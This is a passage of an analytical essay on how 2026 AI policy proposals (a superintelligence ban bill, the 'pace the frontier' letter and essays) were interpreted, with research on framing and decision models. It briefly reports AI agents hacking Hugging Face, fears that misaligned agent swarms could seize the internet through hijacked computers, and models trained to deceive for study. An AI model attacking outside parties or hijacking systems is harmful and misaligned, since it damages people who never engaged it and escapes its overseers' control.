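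Schlangen's reading is the more natural one, because the sponsors were describing present models when they used the word "automating", and they offered those models' abilities as a reason to act. A defender of the bill could reply that automating the process of research means automating all of it, and that current models still work alongside people. A court might accept this. But on Schlangen's reading the bill's title is misleadingly narrow, because most voters would not guess that a ban on superintelligence could make it a crime to possess a model they used last week, with up to twenty years in prison for some violations.

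The precursor list could also hinder safety research. Researchers sometimes train a model to deceive people so that they can study how to detect deception. Without an exemption, they would be forbidden to possess such a model and would lose one way to find out whether a stronger system could be safe.

Schlangen also makes a more general but weaker complaint, that the bill would punish systems for what they could do and not for harm they have done. Governments restrict explosives and dangerous germs on the same basis, and waiting for harm is no use if it might be irreversible. People who doubt the danger will find the penalties absurd, but their disagreement is about how dangerous the systems are.

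His headline refers to "today's AI", which is still too broad if it means all current AI. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems and that he was excited about possible medical breakthroughs. A small program that reads X-rays has none of the traits that Roll Call and Schlangen describe.

Casar's later slogan was less clear than the bill. In November he posted "Ban RSI", meaning recursive self-improvement, a term the bill uses once and never defines. When a podcast interviewer asked him about it, he described a narrower "skinny bill" to stop such work from going on unabated until people had better control of the situation. Unlike the post, his answer included a condition for lifting the restrictions, though a vague one.

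### A pause, a ban, or the end of all AI development

In the bill's first hours, before its full text was public, people could have got quite different ideas of it from social media. Sanders posted that the world needs "an immediate global PAUSE on advanced AI development" and that he was introducing legislation "to do just that". He didn't mention the permanent ban in that post, but in another, reported by Axios, he asked for both the pause and the ban. A few hours later, the commentator Andrew Curran posted that "all AI development in the United States will be paused", that systems matching or exceeding human performance would be banned, and that violators would face twenty years in prison.

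Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, reproduces both posts, Curran's with about 309,000 views and Sanders's with about 111,000. Curran overstated the scope of the pause by writing "all" where the sponsors had written "advanced", but he was right about the ban and stayed close to the official summary's wording. Sanders described the pause correctly but made his proposal sound milder than it was. Someone who saw only Sanders's post and later learned about the permanent ban would have good reason to be suspicious the next time a politician asked for a pause.

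Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of AI companies, treated the two parts separately. He was "OK with the tweet", thought a temporary pause might be necessary, perhaps for several years, and supported an AI agency. But he rejected the permanent ban as too broad and likely to leave the United States behind. He thought its sponsors were naive about how hard it is to measure whether a machine matches a human, and complained that they focused too much on hypothetical dangers and too little on present ones.

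Marcus preferred wording by Anthony Aguirre, under which developers could build systems of greater combined intelligence, generality and autonomy "only if and when" they showed an independent authority, with high assurance, that they had sufficient control. Narrow tools could continue. In 2023 Finke had cited Aguirre as someone who wanted certain AI never to be built, so this wording is a notable change. It might forbid the same systems as the bill for many years, but a company could end the restriction on its own system by meeting the standard, whereas under the bill it would have to persuade Congress to repeal the law. Marcus thought this would give companies an incentive to do the safety work.

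Other critics mostly responded to the broadest version of the proposal. ITIF (2026), the think tank behind the Luddite Award, replied on the day of the announcement that "banning advances in artificial intelligence would be a profound mistake". The pause would stop some advances temporarily, but the permanent ban covers only the most advanced AI, and ITIF's examples of lost benefits, such as faster medical research and lower costs for families, don't all depend on superintelligence. The Patriot Post's headline, *Sanders Wants to Criminalize AI* (2026), omitted every limit on the proposal's scope. By contrast, the Alliance for Secure AI, which shares the sponsors' worry, told Roll Call that the sponsors deserved credit but that "a more measured approach" was necessary.

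Sanders varied the strength of his request by audience. In a statement for the bill's introduction, he said that people racing towards a cliff don't just ease off the gas but "hit the brakes". In an interview with Cappelletti for the same occasion, he said it doesn't take a genius to say "slow it down". Not all of the bill's supporters wanted what it would do. Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind who was speaking for himself, endorsed a ban on superintelligence as a positive change "for the foreseeable future", which is less than a permanent ban.

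### Do strong demands help or harm moderate ones?

Calls for a ban might make people who want only a slower pace look extreme too, or might help them by making a slowdown sound reasonable in comparison. Sociologists call the more extreme part of a movement its radical flank, and have tested both possibilities, though in movements for other causes.

*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two online experiments with 2,772 participants in total, one about animal rights and one about climate change. Participants read about a moderate group, described the same way each time, and a second group in the same movement, whose demands or methods varied. When the second group used radical methods, such as destroying property, participants saw the moderate group as less radical, identified with it more and supported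 it more. Radical demands alone did not have this effect.

That last result matters most for AI. Yudkowsky, Hinton and Sanders have made radical demands by ordinary methods, namely a magazine article, a public statement and a bill. If the experiments carry over, their demands should neither help nor hurt moderates much. Yudkowsky did mention airstrikes, but he was proposing that governments use force under a treaty, not that campaigners do so. Some protesters have blocked the entrance to OpenAI's offices or gone on hunger strike outside AI companies, which is closer to what the researchers tested, but far fewer people have heard of these protests.

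Ostarek and colleagues studied a real campaign in *Radical climate protests linked to increases in public support for moderate organizations* (2024). In November 2022, activists from Just Stop Oil disrupted the M25, the motorway around London, for a week. The polling company YouGov surveyed 1,415 people for the researchers before and after the protests. Support for Friends of the Earth, a much more moderate group, rose from about 50% to about 53%, and people who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil tended to identify more with Friends of the Earth. The study had no comparison group that missed the protests, so other news that week might explain part of this small rise. Still, the result agrees with the experiments, and there is little sign of a large backlash against the moderates.

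In both studies, people could easily tell the moderates from the radicals because they were different organisations. In AI, the same people or groups often make both moderate and radical demands. The Future of Life Institute has asked for research, a pause and a prohibition at different times, and Sanders and Casar put a pause and a permanent ban into one bill. Marcus and the Alliance for Secure AI presented themselves as the moderate alternative to that bill, as the contrast effect would predict. But Marcus had signed the pause letter in 2023, so the bill is unlikely to be what made a pause acceptable to him. The Stop Rogue AI Act, a milder bill with voluntary guidelines that was introduced on the same day, according to Common Dreams, would allow a fairer test. Researchers could show some people that bill alone and others both bills, to see whether the ban made voluntary guidelines more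 popular.

They would also need to ask what people thought each bill would do. The climate studies measured support, but a person can come to support Friends of the Earth more while still believing that it wants exactly what Just Stop Oil wants.

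## How was the 2026 call to "pace the frontier" heard?

Most people heard "pace the frontier" as a call to slow down. Employees of the leading AI companies introduced the phrase in July 2026, in a letter asking for the means to slow development later, so that reading was too strong at first. It was right by September, when Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, used the phrase for a slowdown he wanted to begin at once. Neither he nor the employees asked for a pause or a ban, and reporters seldom said they had.

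### The employees' letter

*Pacing the Frontier* appeared on 28 July, days after the news that OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face. It is only a few sentences long, and thezvi reproduces it in full. The signatories write that the leading companies think they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then grow "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". They say that society "may need the option to buy time", but that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, and that the world lacks the tools to slow everyone together. They therefore ask the US government to support an international effort to build those tools.

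If the government agreed to all of this, no company would have to slow down. The signatories don't say what should trigger pacing, how much development should slow, or when the pacing would end. They want to be able to pace "the frontier of automated AI development", which, taken literally, includes AI that does AI research but excludes the work of human programmers. But an earlier sentence in the call mentions "frontier-wide progress", so they may have meant something broader.

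The letter had 1,134 signatures, 267 of them anonymous, when akrolsmir (2026) copied the list in *Pacing the Frontier* on the first day. thezvi reported 1,224 a day later, and Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, later reported 1,324. thezvi also relays an estimate that the early signatories made up about 10% of Anthropic's employees, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's. But they included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter.

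The signatories' own statements, which thezvi also collected, vary widely. Dean Ball of OpenAI did not know whether slowing down would ever be necessary, but thought it negligent to have no plan for doing so. A colleague who signed as "viemccoy" was "not in favor of stopping" and promised to fight to ensure "we don't pause forever". Micah Carroll, also at OpenAI, thought the world might urgently want a coordinated slowdown "or an indefinite ban on AI development", and should prepare for either. Leo Gao, another OpenAI researcher, wrote that "to survive we must coordinate to slow down".

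People who signed the 2023 pause letter disagreed as widely as the 2026 signatories, and some of them opposed what they had signed. The 2026 signatories could support what they signed despite their disagreements, just as someone who hopes never to use a brake and someone who wants to use it next month can both ask for one to be fitted.

### How outlets and supporters described the letter

The employees wanted a way to slow AI rather than a slowdown itself. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* kept that distinction in its headline, and the article added that the letter was "not a call to stop". Notebookcheck's headline, *OpenAI and Anthropic staff ask Washington to slow AI down*, omitted "a way" and so reported a demand for a slowdown. The summary underneath corrected this by explaining that the employees wanted tools to slow development "if necessary".

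Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) had the same problem. The headline refers to a slowdown, while the text more carefully describes a framework "capable of throttling AI development". Axios also reported that Sam Altman had discussed with White House officials the "need" to slow AI development, but the remark it quoted was about "the need to pace it as the models get more capable". The paraphrase was fair to Altman, who later confirmed that by pacing he meant going slower, but it shows how quickly a reporter can turn "pace" into "slow".

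MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* avoided the problem by quoting the employees' own word. This is faithful, but a reader unfamiliar with the word learns little from it. Fortune (2026) still used the old vocabulary when discussing the letter's call for international coordination, mentioning the long-held belief that "pausing AI development" would give China an advantage.

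Supporters also simplified the request. *We Should Slow Down* (2026), whose author missed the chance to sign because of a holiday, was "categorically in favor" of the petition and treated it as a case for slowing down now so that society could adapt. The employees had not asked for an immediate slowdown.

In 2023, outlets mostly left out the limit on which systems the pause would cover. In these examples, outlets and their readers mostly changed the timing, describing an option for later as something wanted now. They usually left out the word "automated" as well. A handful of headlines is too small a sample to show how common either change was, but thezvi also complained that many opponents began by ignoring the difference between preparing to intervene and intervening.

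Two of the objections that The Next Web collected depend partly on that difference. The economist Christian Catalini asked, "If the US labs pace themselves, why would China wait?" The employees had asked for an international effort because they did not expect one country to slow down alone, so his question is about a proposal they had not made. A better objection would be that the letter does not explain why China would join. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, wrote of the companies' leaders that "they could just stop". They could, but each would be stopping only their own company, and the signatories wanted a way to slow their rivals at the same time. Sinofsky's remark is more damaging as a comment on sincerity, because a chief executive who thinks the pace is dangerous can at least slow his own company a little while he waits for a treaty.

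### The argument over the word "pace"

Nate Soares had the opposite complaint, that the letter as a whole was too soft for a danger that could kill everyone. He was glad it existed and thought its request "pretty decent", but in a clause-by-clause review he called "pace" a "weasel-word". He also suspected that the public would take "emerging risks" to mean today's misbehaving models, while some signatories meant machines that replace humanity. He would have written that society may need "the option to stop before automated AI research accelerates out of control".

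thezvi quoted the review at length and disagreed about the word. He thought choosing "pace" over "pause", "slowdown" or "shutdown" was "a very strong move", because people could sign without taking a position on how much intervention was needed, or when. He liked Soares's sentence better on its merits but expected that "stop" would have cost the letter many signatures. He was probably right, since viemccoy, for one, had welcomed it while rejecting any stop.

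Soares's sentence is still the more informative one. Its "may need" makes clear that it isn't a demand for action now, and readers can see from it that governments might one day use these tools to halt automated research altogether. People who would object to a halt can't see that possibility in the word "pace". Carroll wanted the option of an indefinite ban, whereas Daniel Eth understood "pace" as merely declining an enormous acceleration. People with such different views could agree on the word because it left their disagreement for later. That is reasonable in a letter that only asks for preparation, but the word becomes a poorer choice once somebody proposes a policy.

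Anthropic was already defending itself against a related suspicion, that it wanted to ban open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. That July, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and others had backed a letter in favour of such models. Anthropic did not sign it. Three days later it published its own position, stating, as Willison reports, that it "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". In the same response it called for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs.

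The denial concerns what Anthropic had asked for, but critics may have been worried about the effects of its policies. Suppose a law required every developer to be able to withdraw a dangerous model after release. Nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have downloaded, so the law would ban powerful open-weight models without mentioning them. A company can truthfully deny wanting a ban and still support rules that would act as one, but critics who make this charge need to say which rule they mean.

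### A slowdown that should start now

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) went well beyond the letter he had signed. On 12 September he wrote that companies "must slow the pace" at which they improve their models' capabilities, though he added that progress would still seem fast. His first reason was that AI progress had sped up drastically since about that summer because AI was helping to build its successors. His second was the Hugging Face attack, which had shown him what a swarm of agents might do. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm, just as badly aligned, could take over the entire internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers.

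His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators, such as METR, the kind of access its employees have. They would check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help to assess how it trains its models. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately.
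2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress". Competitors who agree to hold back may break competition law, so Amodei asked Washington for an antitrust waiver, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify that everyone complies.

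Anthropic's unilateral step does not slow anything by itself. Evaluators can report publicly whether a company keeps to a limit, but the limits come in the later steps, which depend on rivals and governments. Amodei also wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". It means that companies take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and that outsiders confirm that they have.

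Amodei distanced himself from the 2023 letter as well. He thought "pausing or slowing" AI had made little sense then because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. Models at the time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He argued that researchers can learn much more from current models, and that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger.

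This answers Dwarkesh Patel's question, "Pause to do what?", better than the 2025 statement on superintelligence did. It is less fair to the 2023 letter. The Future of Life Institute wanted to use the pause for research, but also for outside audits, new regulators and shared safety protocols, none of which required a model capable of deception. Amodei's own first step is a form of outside oversight that companies could have begun in 2023. He also presented "pausing" and "slowing" as a single idea, although readers of his essay were supposed to distinguish them.

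Reporters generally understood that he wanted a slowdown. Superville and Tang (2026) wrote in *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* that he thought the industry should "put the brakes on" so that safety measures could catch up. That phrase suggests stopping a little more than his text does. Investors seem to have taken him seriously. *Trump dismisses need for guardrails as a 'SICK conspiracy' against AI* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the following Monday, shares fell 3.5% at Nvidia and 10.7% at SoftBank, a large investor in OpenAI. But the falls don't measure how people read the essay, because investors already feared that AI shares were overpriced, and OpenAI would probably delay its stock-market listing, which was a further problem for SoftBank. Investors also had reason to sell if they expected only slower growth in demand for chips, rather than a ban.

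### Executives who agreed

Sam Altman replied on the day the essay appeared that "we need to pace the frontier" and that OpenAI would also admit independent evaluators. *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026) noted that the two men "don't agree on very much". Three days later, according to *Sam Altman* (Constantin, 2026), Altman explained that pacing is not stopping. He expected progress to remain rapid, "but it should be slower than it otherwise could be", because monitoring and safety cases (documented arguments that a system is safe enough to use) have significant costs. Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026) adds that he thought the cost worthwhile to maintain confidence that American companies were developing AI responsibly.

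Altman had understood the proposal, but his version of it was slightly weaker. Amodei wanted to slow the growth of capabilities on purpose, whereas in Altman's explanation companies go slower because safety work takes time and money. If that work came to need little of either, they could speed up again without breaking any promise. OpenAI had not ruled out stopping for good, either. Days before the essay, its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, had called for international ways of deciding "when and how development should slow or stop".

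Demis Hassabis thought "the details need working through, but the direction is correct", according to Huamani (2026), in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*. He had already proposed a standards body, probably funded by the industry, that would test frontier models in areas relevant to national security. Nothing in his reply suggests that he understood pacing to mean halting, and he clearly had not agreed to every step.

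**Elon Musk** reposted the essay with only the words "Dario is right", so it is unclear which parts he agreed with. That summer he had suggested giving competitors "a week or two" to review each new model, since they understand the technology better than officials do and have an incentive to find faults. This would delay each release only briefly, a much milder measure than the pause he had endorsed in 2023.

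**Satya Nadella**, the chief executive of Microsoft, welcomed "deliberate pacing" and embedded evaluators but insisted that "a handful of entities" must not control the process. He wanted other countries, other fields and universities to have a say. This is the best of the friendly objections. If the leading companies agree on how fast the frontier may move, they also decide how long their weaker competitors have to catch up and, perhaps, how long everyone else must wait for a new medicine. An antitrust waiver would make such an agreement legal but would not include anyone outside those companies in it.

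### Executives who refused

Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, understood the proposal but rejected its central feature, telling NBC that he did not think "we need some kind of industrywide coordination" (Reuters, *Zuckerberg pushes back against industrywide AI slowdown*, 2026). He thought each laboratory should take the time it needs when it sees a problem, and gave the example of Meta, which had delayed its agent Muse over safety and security concerns without waiting for anyone else (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*, 2026). He had already argued in a post on 15 September that customers would not want misaligned agents and that companies face significant liability for harm.

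His argument works best for harm to customers. But OpenAI's agents attacked a company that had not asked them to do anything, and a model that speeds up research inside a laboratory may never be used by a customer. Liability helps with harm to outsiders, provided the developer can pay for the damage, but it does little about models used only inside the laboratory.

Zuckerberg was closer to the advocates of pacing than his refusal suggests. He recommended "committing the significant majority of compute towards serving people" over racing towards recursive self-improvement (quoted in The News International, *Why Mark Zuckerberg isn’t backing calls to slow down AI development*, 2026). The AI Futures Project had proposed a similar rule, with a minimum of 70%, as a way to pace the frontier, but Zuckerberg opposed requiring everyone to do this.

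**Jensen Huang** also understood the call and disagreed with it. At a conference on 15 September, shortly after Amodei spoke there, he said that a company should pause if its product isn't safe and otherwise "run as fast as they can". He saw no need for new laws and called the choice between speed and safety a false one. He may well be right about finished products, since a company can sometimes build something both quickly and safely. But Amodei was concerned about an earlier stage, when development outruns the developers' understanding of what they have built.

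The two leading opponents of pacing both accepted that a company should sometimes pause, a stronger word than Amodei would use for his own plan. They disagreed with him about whether rivals and governments should be involved. News coverage obscured what the disagreement was about. Kitson (2026), in *Meta chief pushes back on AI slowdown calls*, presented Zuckerberg as resisting "growing calls to pause or slow AI development", although Amodei had ruled out a halt and Zuckerberg did not object to a company slowing itself down.

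### The White House

According to Superville and Tang, reporters asked President Trump on 13 September, while he was watching golf in Ireland, whether the AI industry should slow down or be regulated. Trump replied that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way, "because whoever wins AI wins". He conceded that "we can put guardrails", but blamed the warnings on unnamed "negative forces" who were "bringing up things that won't happen".

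In that answer, Trump did not seem to misunderstand the word "slow". He thought that the danger was imaginary and that slowing down would mean losing to China. The second objection is strong against a slowdown in one country. It is weaker against Amodei's plan, which includes an attempt to bring China in, but it applies fully if China refuses or cheats.

Trump's post the next day is harder to defend as a reading of anybody's proposal. Of the prominent respondents, he came closest to hearing a call to give up AI. He wrote that there was a "SICK conspiracy going on against AI and Data Centers", which only China was happy about, and that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. The Associated Press treated this as a reply to the technology leaders. If it was, he cast people who wanted to build AI more slowly as enemies of AI and grouped them with residents who oppose data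 centres because of electricity bills and water use. Yet Amodei begins his essay with the hope that AI will cure most major diseases within a decade.

David Sacks, an investor who co-chairs a White House advisory council, replied more cleverly, telling the AI leaders that the easiest way not to build superintelligence was "for you to agree not to build it". Amodei had asked for slower development, but Sacks answered as if he had asked for superintelligence never to be built. Sacks also pointed out, correctly, that these leaders set the pace themselves. But an agreement among competitors might be illegal without the waiver they wanted from Washington.

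Some politicians repeated the request accurately. Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader in the House, wanted action "so that we can slow down", as the chief executives had proposed. The administration's refusal was also less complete than Trump's remarks suggested. By November, Amodei could cite a new hotline with China for reporting AI incidents and a White House accord on superintelligence that called for steps similar to his embedded evaluators.

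### Part 2 and the speed limit

On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) turned the plan into an outline for legislation. By then Sanders and Casar had introduced their bill to ban superintelligence, and he was blunter than before, calling stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He argued that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that the benefits of AI are great, and that it can be built safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that AI could not be built safely.

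His first two reasons also count against slowing down, though less heavily, because a slowdown still postpones cures and gives rivals time. If American companies were a year ahead, they could lose six months and still lead, but a two-year halt would put them behind. Much therefore depends on the size of the lead, which outsiders find hard to measure. Calling a halt infeasible also fits poorly with Anthropic's earlier argument that the world would benefit from being able to halt frontier development temporarily. If a halt is infeasible because nobody could verify it, the tools that the July signatories asked for might make it feasible.

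Under the first three of the outline's five principles, companies would assess risks, submit to tests and audits, and admit embedded evaluators. The fourth sets speed limits to keep recursive self-improvement from becoming complete, and the fifth is pacing itself. In September, "pacing" had been the name of the whole plan, including the evaluators. In November it was still the title but also the name of one principle, so a legislator who agrees to "pacing" could reasonably ask whether she has accepted the whole plan or only the fifth principle.

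The speed limit is the most concrete item, because Anthropic adopted a version of it at once. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use that model for research to improve the capabilities of later models. Amodei conceded that this is much shorter than the 60 days or more he discusses elsewhere in the essay. He argued that even a short wait prevents each new model from immediately starting work on its successor and gives people time to study the new model first.

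To see why a fixed wait works like a speed limit, suppose a company uses each model to build the next one and stops all work on the successor during the wait.

| Time to build each model | Models per year, no wait | With a 14-day wait | With a 60-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 days | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| 6 days | 61 | 18 | 5 or 6 |

The 14-day wait hardly matters at the slower rate of building, but at the faster rate it prevents about 70% of the new models. However quickly the company builds, it cannot produce more than 26 a year. The real effect would be smaller, because people and older models could keep working on the successor during the wait. The wait applies only to Anthropic unless legislators or rivals adopt it.

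Amodei also announced that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the company wanted the time to improve its security and the quality of the model's alignment. By the usual definition, this is a pause. OpenAI had also paused some training that year. The leaders of both companies were therefore defending a policy of not stopping after they had stopped particular projects. The two positions are consistent, because holding back one training run doesn't stop the rest of the industry, but a careful listener could still find them confusing.

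Landymore's article makes two small changes of the familiar kind, though neither makes the proposal sound like a ban. It opens by saying that Anthropic was holding off *releasing* its next model, then correctly describes a delay in pretraining. It also reports a call for a "speed limit" on AI development, but the limit in Amodei's list of principles is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement.

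The more common reaction to such announcements was that the companies were doing too little. Landymore mocked Altman, who had published his own warning the same day, for worrying about the speed of AI: "If only there was someone who could do something about it." Sinofsky had made the same complaint in July, and a two-week wait only partly answers it. Anyone who believes, as Soares does, that the first serious failure could be the last will think 14 days far too short. Reece (2026), in *Today's AI safety posts*, agreed that it isn't long but thought it would limit the "recursive" part of recursive self-improvement. He also noticed that Amodei was mainly concerned with how fast AI advances, while OpenAI's leaders now wanted limits on how much smarter than people it may become.

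## Why do listeners infer a ban from a warning?

David Sacks turned Amodei's warning into a call for a ban. Listeners who do this are sometimes careless, but they can also reach that conclusion by reasoning. They may think the danger is too great for any other response, assume a remedy that the warning didn't state, or expect a pause to become permanent. Dislike of the likely remedy and distrust of the person giving the warning can also influence them. Psychologists, lawyers and philosophers have studied these habits in other debates. Researchers who test messages about AI have mostly measured how worried people become and which policies they favour, rather than what people think the person giving the warning wants.

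### When a ban looks like the only safe choice

If AI might kill everyone, the obvious response is not to build it. Whether that is the best response depends on what else people could do, as an invented example shows. Let a good outcome be worth 1, having no advanced AI be worth 0, and a catastrophe be worth −L, so that L measures how bad the catastrophe is compared with how good success would be. Building now carries a 10% risk of catastrophe. Building after a delay carries a 4% risk, because safety research has had time to advance, but the delay costs 0.05 in lost benefits. The expected values are:

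- Build now: 0.9 − 0.1L
- Build after a delay: 0.96 − 0.04L − 0.05, or 0.91 − 0.04L
- Ban: 0

| L | Build now | Delay | Ban | Best of "build now" and "ban" | Best of all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.4 | 0.71 | 0 | Build now | Delay |
| 15 | −0.6 | 0.31 | 0 | Ban | Delay |
| 25 | −1.6 | −0.09 | 0 | Ban | Ban |

A ban is better than building now when L is above 9, but it is better than delay only when L is above 22.75, where 0.91 − 0.04L falls below zero. Between those values, at L = 15 for example, delay is the best option, but someone who sees only "build" or "ban" will choose the ban. They may well assume that the person giving the warning also prefers a ban.

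The result depends heavily on how much the delay reduces the risk. At L = 15, the risk has to fall below about 6% for delay to be better than a ban. If it fell only to 8%, delay would be worth −0.33, and a ban would be the best of the three options. Yudkowsky and Soares think a few years of delay would make AI very little safer, so they can favour a ban without having overlooked any option.

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) starts with a similar choice between building now and never building, but reaches the opposite answer. Bostrom counts only the life expectancy of people alive today. He assumes they have an average of 40 years left without superintelligence. With it, medicine could hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives about 1,400 years. Launching superintelligence at once would therefore lengthen the average life unless the risk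 of killing everyone were above about 97%. In the terms of the example above, success gains 1,360 years and catastrophe loses 40, so L is about 0.03. On Bostrom's count, a 10% risk is hardly any reason not to build now, though it is a conclusive reason for someone whose L is 15.

Bostrom then asks when to launch, instead of whether to. Waiting gives safety research time to reduce the risk, but people go on dying of ordinary causes in the meantime. In his simplest model, the best waiting time in years is

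t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

where p is the risk of catastrophe today, r is the rate at which safety work reduces it, m₀ is the yearly death rate now (1 in 40), and m₁ is the death rate after a successful launch (1 in 1,400). A negative result means launching at once. The formula gives these waits:

| Share of the remaining risk removed each year | Best wait if the risk today is 20% | Best wait if the risk today is 50% |
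|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None |
| 10% | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years |

Waiting achieves too little to be worth the deaths when safety work is very slow, and only a short wait is needed when it is very fast. Bostrom's more elaborate models assume that researchers learn fastest once they have the dangerous system to study. In these models, it is often best to build the system quickly and then pause for a few months or years before releasing it fully, an approach he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". So even someone with a very small L, who would reject a ban, can want a pause if that is an option.

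These numbers also leave out future generations. In the post that introduced *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* to an online forum, Bostrom advised against fixating on specific figures and said the paper omitted other important factors. Some readers still reduced it to one of two options. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström described it as an argument for "AI accelerationism", a position he finds abhorrent. He had grounds for the label, since in many of Bostrom's scenarios the best launch date is earlier than it would otherwise be, but the label leaves out the pause.

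Some polling evidence suggests that support for a ban depends on the alternative. For the AI Policy Institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026), pollsters surveyed 1,007 likely American voters in June. According to the institute's summary, *The AI Safety Majority*, 57% would ban a local data centre if the alternative was one built under no AI-specific rules, but only 38% would if the alternative was one with mandatory safeguards. This is a real effect of the kind in the example, but it concerns a building in the voter's own area, and the institute uses the result to argue for safeguards. The voters were also giving their own preferences rather than inferring what someone else was calling for.

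### Requests that the author leaves out

A warning can suggest a remedy without naming one. The communication scholar Robert Entman argued in 1993 that to frame a subject is to make some aspects of it prominent in a way that promotes a definition of the problem, a cause, a moral judgment or a remedy. During the Cold War, for example, American news reports treated certain civil wars abroad as a problem, blamed communist rebels, and condemned them, which made American support for the other side look like the natural solution. Entman noted that a text need not include all four elements, and that readers may come away with a different frame from the one the writer intended.

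The remedy that readers infer from a warning about AI probably depends a good deal on the cause the author names. If she blames companies for building ever more powerful models, the natural remedy is for them to stop, whereas a shortage of safety researchers would suggest training more of them. She could give the same probability of extinction in both cases. "Pause Giant AI Experiments", an open letter from 2023, blamed an "out-of-control race", and readers can easily infer from this that the race should end.

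The philosopher Paul Grice explained how speakers convey things they don't say. In one of his examples, a driver says he is out of petrol, and a passer-by replies that there is a garage round the corner. She hasn't said that the garage is open, but the driver can assume she thinks so, because otherwise her remark would be no help. Grice called this unstated meaning an implicature. Someone who tells a legislator that AI could kill everyone, without saying what should be done, also seems to want something. Because the danger is enormous, the legislator may reasonably guess that the speaker wants an equally drastic response.

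Grice's account gives a different result when the warning includes a request. Listeners expect a cooperative speaker to be as informative as the conversation requires, which is why "some of the guests have left" usually implies that others are still there. Similarly, a person who asks for a six-month pause implies that she is not asking for a permanent one. A listener who still hears a ban must have missed part of the request, believe that she is hiding her real aim, or believe that a ban will follow regardless of what she wants.

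Speakers can also cancel an implied meaning by denying it, as the Future of Life Institute did when it wrote that it was not asking for a pause on AI development in general. The denial worked only for people who read it, and several headline writers left it out.

The 22-word statement of May 2023 shows how readers can add a request that a text doesn't contain. Critics at the time did not read it as calling for a ban, probably because the heads of AI companies had signed it. But *Measuring the Machine* (2026) groups it with the March letter as "*The Pause letters*" and describes both as calling for a pause in AI research. The statement did not call for a pause, and even the March letter asked for something much narrower. With less attention on who had signed, it was easy to attribute the same request to both texts.

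Experiments have shown that an AI warning can change people's views in one sitting. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), Hou, Hao and colleagues gave 97 of their American participants excerpts from three articles about catastrophic risks. Reading them substantially changed participants' perceptions of AI. The questions covered who is responsible for harm, whether people might lose control, whether AI will replace workers, whether safety testing is effective, and whether AI is good for society. One passage compares AI with nuclear weapons and says that "immediate, proactive measures are needed", without saying which. The researchers did not ask participants what they thought these measures were, so the results can't show whether readers inferred a ban.

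The other 718 participants read neutral articles, and describing AI in human terms, such as saying that a model "thinks", made little or no difference. Survey researchers have long known that changing one word can matter, as when a question says "forbid" instead of "not allow", but many changes of wording, like this one, have no detectable effect.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a larger change after Nate Soares spoke at Harvard in March. The audience's median estimate of the risk from AI developed unimpeded rose from 50% to 70%, and 96% of those who responded afterwards agreed that the danger should be a global priority. People who choose to attend such a talk are not typical. Soares also openly wants a ban, so anyone who left thinking he wanted one had understood him correctly. A better test would use a warning that makes no request and also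 ask listeners what its author wants governments to do.

### Doubting the danger because of the cure

People may also reason backwards from the remedy. In *Solution Aversion*, Campbell and Kay (2014) proposed that people are often sceptical about a problem because they dislike the solution they associate with it. Their four studies dealt mostly with the environment. In one experiment, Republicans and Democrats read the same statement that global temperatures would rise by 3.2 degrees in the twenty-first century, and then considered a proposed policy, which varied.

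*Denying Problems When We Don't Like the Solutions* (Duke University, 2014) reports that when the policy emphasised a carbon tax or other regulation, 22% of Republicans believed that temperatures would rise at least as much as the statement said. When the policy emphasised the free market, for example through new green technology, 55% did. Democrats' beliefs did not depend on the policy. The effect isn't peculiar to conservatives. In a study about crime, the people who showed it were those with liberal views on guns, who were more likely to play down the frequency of violent home break-ins when the proposed solution was looser gun laws.

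Each experiment had between 120 and 188 participants. The researchers divided them by party and policy, so each of the two percentages probably came from a few dozen people, and the true gap could be considerably smaller or larger than 33 points. The researchers themselves wanted larger samples.

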